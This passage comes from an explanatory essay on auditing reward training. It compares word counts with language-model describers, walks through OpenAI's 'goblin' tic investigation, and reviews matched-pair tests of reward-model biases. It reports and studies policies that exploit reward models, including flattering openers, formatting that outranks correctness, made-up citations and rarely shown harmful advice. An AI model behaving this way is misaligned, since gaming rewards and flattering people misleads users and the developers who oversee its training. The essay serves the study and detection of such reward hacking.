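| False claims | No (R) | No, but it can suggest answers to check (R) | No (R) | Reported twice, missed once (E) |
| Rare harmful advice | No (R) | Only if the wording recurs (R) | Only if the answers share a subject (R) | Yes, at 3.4% of pairs (E) |

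The two E's for clusters come from Jiang and colleagues' clustering experiments on film descriptions and news paragraphs. The E for hedging comes from VibeCheck, which found that Llama and the two models compared with it differed in how often they expressed uncertainty. Describers have most of the E's because researchers have tested them most on this kind of task. An R is not always weaker than an E. The R for log-odds ratios, which can't show a change in length, follows from arithmetic, while the E for "reported twice" depends on a judge that was not allowed to check facts.

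The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, so they knew in advance what the reward favoured. Somebody could do the same with separate rewards for exclamation marks, hedging and confident false claims, train each policy to several distances from the base policy, and give every method the same 1,000 pairs. Each method's score would be the smallest distance at which it identifies the right change without also reporting changes on a null split.

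### The case for counts and the case for describers

The first argument for word counts is that they take little compute. A laptop can tally the 600,000 words of the invented example in seconds, while checking ten axes on 839 pairs as VibeCheck does, with two judges and two orders, takes 33,560 calls to a language model. The difference hardly matters for a single comparison, because a developer who can afford to train a policy can afford a describer, but it does matter when reporting on every checkpoint of a run or repeating the comparison a few hundred times on shuffled data to see what chance produces.

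Repeatability is a stronger argument for the cheap methods. A count gives the same result on the same answers every time, in any order. Dunlap and colleagues warn that rerunning VibeCheck can give different axes and results, and whether the planted correlations were found depended on the order of the texts. If a describer reports flattery at one checkpoint and not at the next, the policy may have changed or the describer may have read a different sample. An analyst can avoid some of this by fixing the list of claims after the first run and having the judge check the same list at each checkpoint. The judge is still inconsistent, as the two answers about Morocco showed, but its errors partly average out over hundreds of pairs.

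The third premise, that counts are exact, is true only of how often a rule matches, and the rule may have little to do with what the analyst cares about. An increase in "sorry" could mean more apologies or more sympathy. Jiang and colleagues say most work on describing differences uses language models because term statistics can be readable and still miss the context.

The case for describers begins with changes that have no fixed wording. For example, a policy can give dangerous advice in ordinary words. Describers notice such changes only some of the time, depending first on how much they read. If 3.4% of pairs show the harmful advice, a describer that reads 20 pairs has an even chance of seeing none. The describer that found the advice had read all 1,000 pairs.

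The judge catches a describer's claims that don't hold up on new answers, which is much better than having no check. It is less useful against mistakes that the describer and the judge share, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both jobs. The judge also checks only the claims it receives, so these scores don't account for differences that the describer didn't mention.

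The scores for interest and abstraction should carry little weight here either. The rater is instructed to give lower interest scores to claims that are "purely stylistic (unless clearly impactful)", and the claim about tables in Gemini got the lowest possible score. But somebody studying a reward model would want to know about a twentyfold rise in tables.

The evidence favours running the counts and word lists first and using a describer on what they leave unexplained. VibeCheck's last step already does something similar with its own axes. An analyst could put length, bullets, openers and the top few log-odds words into a classifier, have it guess which policy wrote each answer, and send the describer only the pairs the classifier gets wrong. Pairs with an obvious compliment or an extra 240 words would mostly drop out, so the describer would no longer fill its list of ten differences with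 things a program had already measured. Nobody has tested this on reward training, and it would miss a change that always comes with a longer answer, because those pairs would drop out too. Running the describer again on a random sample of all the pairs would guard against that.

The analyst can then use counts to check the describer. If it reports more hedging, the analyst can list the hedging phrases in the answers it cites and count them in the rest. The researchers confirmed the tables and equations this way. Neither method catches made-up citations unless somebody looks up the references, or gives the judge a search tool and lets it use outside knowledge.

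## From a changed feature to a reward model's preference

Suppose the rise in complimentary openers in the invented example also appears on fresh prompts, and someone concludes that the policy is exploiting the reward model's preference for compliments. That claim rests on four premises, and the counts support only part of it.

| Premise | Evidence needed | What counts and clusters can supply |
|---|---|---|
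| The feature rose | Answers from both policies to the same prompts, and an estimate of chance variation | All of it, if the feature has a recognizable form |
| Reward training caused the rise | The checkpoint from just before reward training, and ideally a control run with a different reward | The measurements for both runs |
| The reward model scores the feature higher when the content stays the same | Scores for pairs of answers that differ only in the feature | Only a list of features to test |
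| The answer doesn't deserve the extra score | A judgement of quality that doesn't come from the reward model | Nothing |

Comparing the model with its checkpoint from just before reward training rules out earlier training stages as the cause of a change. But developers often combine several reward signals in one run, and one change can cause another, as when longer answers contain more bullets. To test whether a particular reward caused a change, the developer can do a control run that trains the same base policy on the same prompts and changes only the reward. Outsiders can rarely do this, so their claims about causes usually remain guesses.

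### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes an investigation that covered much of this ground. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. The company found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often.

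So a person noticed the words before anyone counted them. A log-odds list could have found "goblin" without anyone suggesting it, but it would have needed a lot of text. A 175% rise needs about 32 uses before and 88 after, in samples of equal size, to pass the strict cut-off for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If the older model used the word once in 10,000 answers (an invented figure), that means 320,000 answers from each model. Once somebody has named the word, the ordinary cut-off of 1.96 applies, and five uses before and 14 after are enough.

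The rise did not look alarming at first. After a larger rise in GPT-5.4, a second analysis showed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

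To examine the rewards, the company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This comparison uses outputs for the same task, but they can differ in more than the creature word. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. To test the word itself, one would replace "goblin" with something plainer in the same output and score it again. The 76.2% also measures only how often the reward scored the creature outputs higher, and the differences could be small. Still, the result is good evidence that this reward made the creature words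 more common, because training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, including any words in them.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of creatures rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the rewarded outputs mention creatures, the model mentions them more often, and developers then reuse the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

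This spread can mislead an analyst in two ways. An analyst who sees goblins in ordinary answers and tests only the rewards used for those answers will not find the one responsible. If the fine-tuning data already contain the tic, the base policy will have it too, so comparing outputs before and after the next round of reward training may show no rise.

The company also found related tics, including mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, presumably because people ask about frogs. A frequency list scores a frog in a biology answer the same way as a pigeon in an answer about spreadsheets, so somebody has to read the examples.

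In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training data with creature words. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this does not isolate the effect of the reward, because retiring the personality also removed its system prompt. GPT-5.5 does not isolate the effect either, because it started training before anyone had found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, and the company added an instruction against them to Codex's prompt.

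### What human raters preferred

Reward models learn from people's choices, so a researcher without access to a reward model can at least ask people which texts they prefer. Juzek and Ward did this after compiling the word table for the two Llama models. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 medical abstracts to keywords, then had the instruct model write 500 short abstracts from each set of keywords. They discarded any abstract that contained one of 21 notorious words, such as "realm" or "groundbreaking", or that was shorter than 90 words or longer than 110. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up its words' percentage increases from the table and dividing by 1,000. They then chose 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair came from the same keywords and were about the same length, but one scored high (7.2 on average) and the other low (1.7 on average).

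They recruited 400 people in countries where English is widely used, including some in Africa and Asia, because technology companies often hire raters there. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. The raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. The chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates that raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time, with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score compares the estimate with zero, but random choice would give 50%. The implied standard error is 52.4/33.2 ≈ 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

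The result also reversed for "nuanced", the word at the top of the table. Raters chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average gap of 5.5 between the two abstracts in a pair. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stuck out to readers, as "delve" does, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and call for more data.

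At most, the experiment shows that raters like these slightly prefer abstracts with many such words. The words themselves may not cause the preference, because the two abstracts in a pair are separate texts that can also differ in sentence structure or content, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't show how any reward model behaves, because none scored the abstracts. A reward model trained on such ratings could reproduce the preference, miss it or exaggerate it.

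Even a slight preference can matter, and the training objective shows why. Under the standard assumption about how people choose, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.1. If training fully maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^{r/τ}. A feature that adds δ to the score, and changes nothing else, therefore has its odds multiplied by

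$$e^{\delta/\tau}.$$

With τ = 0.1, a δ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The rise in compliments from 3% to 41% multiplies the odds by 22, which requires a δ of only 0.31, equivalent to a 58% preference. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the penalty varies a lot between runs, but a large rise in a feature is compatible with a small preference for it.

### Editing one feature and scoring the answer again

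A matched-pair test directly checks whether a reward model prefers the feature. The analyst takes answers that have the feature, removes it, leaves everything else alone, and has the reward model score both versions. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher, with a tie counted as half. A reward model that has no preference for the feature should have a win rate near 50%. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so anything from 43% to 57% is compatible with no preference.

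The mean score gap should be reported with the win rate. A reward model that adds 0.01 to every answer with bold type would have a win rate of 100%, but with τ = 0.1 the added score would raise the odds of bold by only about 10%.

The edit can also affect the score. Deleting the asterisks around bold text leaves the wording unchanged, but removing a list can leave clumsy prose, and the reward model may be penalizing that instead. Adding the feature to answers that lacked it is a useful check, because clumsy editing then lowers the score of the version with the feature. If a language model does the rewriting, its style may show up in every edited answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, address this by rewriting answers to be both longer and shorter, and by separately estimating what all their rewrites have in common.

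For the invented example, the analyst would delete the opening compliment and rescore the rest. For the made-up citations, the analyst would replace each one with a real, relevant reference of the same form and rescore the response. If replacing the citations barely changes the scores, the reward model cannot distinguish the made-up citations from real ones.

### Ordinary reward models

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran matched-pair tests on models that developers had trained or used in the normal way. They collected answers from seven chat models, selected 200 answers with each feature, and removed that feature from them. The table shows some of the win rates, in percent, for the version that kept the feature.

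| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

All six reward models favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emoji, with win rates from 15% to 97%. A rise in emoji therefore can't be attributed to a preference that reward models share, and only testing the one used in training would show whether it favours them. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emoji, but its win rate of 15% means that it usually penalized them. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers fine-tuned to remove several biases, not including formatting, and it preferred lists more strongly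 than FsfairX did.

Comparing answers without editing them can give the wrong direction for a reward model's preference. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested FsfairX on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. FsfairX picked the better answer 90.8% of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks, and 71.1% of the time when it had fewer. In the edited pairs, FsfairX usually scored the version without exclamation marks higher, although the RewardBench results suggest that it prefers them. The two sets of RewardBench pairs may differ in difficulty, or exclamation marks may be correlated with something else that FsfairX rewards, such as length.

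Formatting can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in different styles. The models picked the right answer 84–92% of the time when it was better formatted, 73–76% when both answers had the same formatting, and only 34–54% when the wrong answer was better formatted. The reward model for Tülu 3 changed the most, from 91.9% to 33.9%. The extra score for formatting is undeserved, at least when it puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

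The same study tested how politeness affects one reward model, Skywork-Reward. Adding short polite phrases to the worse answers cut the model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. This loss is modest but relevant to anyone investigating compliments.

Liu and colleagues tested five other reward models, which averaged 52.5% accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is better formatted. They also built a set of pairs from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and accuracy on that set ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. Such a set collects the cases a reward model is most likely to get wrong, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. All the reward models in these tests are openly available, and those that large developers train for their own products may behave differently.

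### Reward models with a planted bias

Researchers also deliberately plant a preference to learn how easily one arises and how it affects a policy. These results show what can happen but provide little evidence of how common such preferences are.

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. The win rate for lists rose from 51.0% to 71.5% with about 100 added pairs, and to 77.5% with about 500. The win rate for bold text rose from 57.5% to 61.0% with about 100 added pairs, and to 88.0% with about 500. The starting rate for bold text suggests that a reward model can favour a format absent from its preference data, although 57.5% is only just outside the range expected by chance.

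Next they trained policies against four of these reward models, from the same base policy and with the same prompts. The goblin investigation had no such control run. The base policy already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four trained policies used more. The reward model with extra bold pairs produced a larger shift towards bold, so the reward caused at least that part of the rise. Methods that score fresh answers from the policy as it changes increased this formatting more than training once on a fixed set of answers did.

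Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report win rates of 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists after planting both preferences. Zhang and colleagues had already published identical figures, and Li's team followed their set-up, so the figures should not count as an independent replication. The new result is that a training method designed to remove the bias lowered the rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

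Li and colleagues also added a flattering opener, "Yes, you are right," to one answer in 80% of the training pairs. In 70% of those pairs, it went on the preferred answer. The reward model then picked the better answer in 86.4% of untouched test pairs, but in only 79.7% of pairs where the worse answer had the opener. When the opener had gone on the preferred answer only 30% of the time in training, accuracy was higher on pairs with the opener than on untouched ones (90.7% against 82.3%). The reward model had learned to favor the opener in the first case and to penalize it in the second.

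A word can also become a clue to the preferred answer without anyone adding it to the preference data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

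When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they contained "AI", it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time. The labels recorded which answer was better but not why, and the reward model learned to favor the word along with quality.

### When the feature travels with quality

A feature can rise even if the reward model gives it no credit at all. If the base policy's answers with the feature are better in other ways, training makes those answers more common and the feature comes along. For a single prompt, full optimization multiplies the odds of a feature F by

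$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\tau}\mid F\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\tau}\mid \text{not } F\right]}.$$

In this ratio, r is the score of the whole answer, so F rises by the same amount whether the feature itself or something that accompanies it raised the score.

Hahm and colleagues showed this with four reward models built by other teams. In matched pairs, all four scored the version without "AI" higher. The researchers then drew up to 16 answers per prompt from their modified model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The word became more common as the number of answers grew. Selection by the reward model caused the rise, even though the reward model does not favour the word.

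They also varied how closely the word "AI" was linked to answer quality, this time using reward models trained on each doctored model's own answers. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the share of answers containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. The researchers created this link themselves, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in normal training.

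Zhang and colleagues' experiments may contain a natural example. Their filtered reward model had a win rate of 51.0% for lists, which is essentially no preference, yet the policy trained with it used more lists. They conclude that filtering the data is not enough to prevent the bias. But lists may also have become more common because the base policy's answers with lists tended to be better or longer.

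An analyst can separate the two explanations by sampling several answers per prompt from the base policy and comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature. The analyst then deletes the feature from the answers that have it and scores them again. If answers that open with a compliment score 0.8 higher than the others, and deleting the compliment raises their score by 0.2, then the compliment lowers the score by 0.2 and whatever accompanies it raises the score by 1.0. The base policy in the invented example opens with a compliment only 3% of the time, so collecting enough of these answers would take a lot of sampling.

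The remedy depends on why the reward model prefers outputs with the feature. If it scores the feature itself too highly, retraining it on matched pairs may help. If the feature merely accompanies better answers, the reward model needs no correction on that point, and the developer has to supply good answers without the feature. Hahm and colleagues tried methods that make reward models more robust, but these did not solve the problem. The two that slowed the spread of "AI" also held back the improvement in the answers.

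Some features help make a response good. A numbered list makes instructions for changing a tyre easier to follow, so a reward model should give it some credit. Sun and colleagues switched off internal features that respond to formatting in their six reward models. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points where the wrong answer was better formatted and fell by 5.1 points where the right answer was better formatted. It fell by only 1.0 point where both answers had the same formatting, so the reward models could still judge content. But when the researchers switched off features in Tülu that they had identified in a different reward model, its accuracy on pairs with the same formatting dropped from 73.8% to 63.4%. They suggest that Tülu was using some of those features to assess clarity and structure.

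A score can therefore be partly undeserved. To help estimate how much, people can judge the same edited pairs as the reward model. If they choose the version with bullets 60% of the time, the standard assumption implies that bullets are worth log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points. A reward model that adds 1.0 over-rewards them by 0.6, provided its scores are on the same scale as the estimate from people's choices. The comparison should be made separately for each type of prompt, since bullets may improve a recipe but not a letter of condolence.

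The judges also need time to read. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality, and judges who did this would make the same mistake as the reward model. People don't need to vote on made-up citations, because a reference that doesn't exist deserves no credit. The matched-pair test only has to show whether the reward model gives it any.
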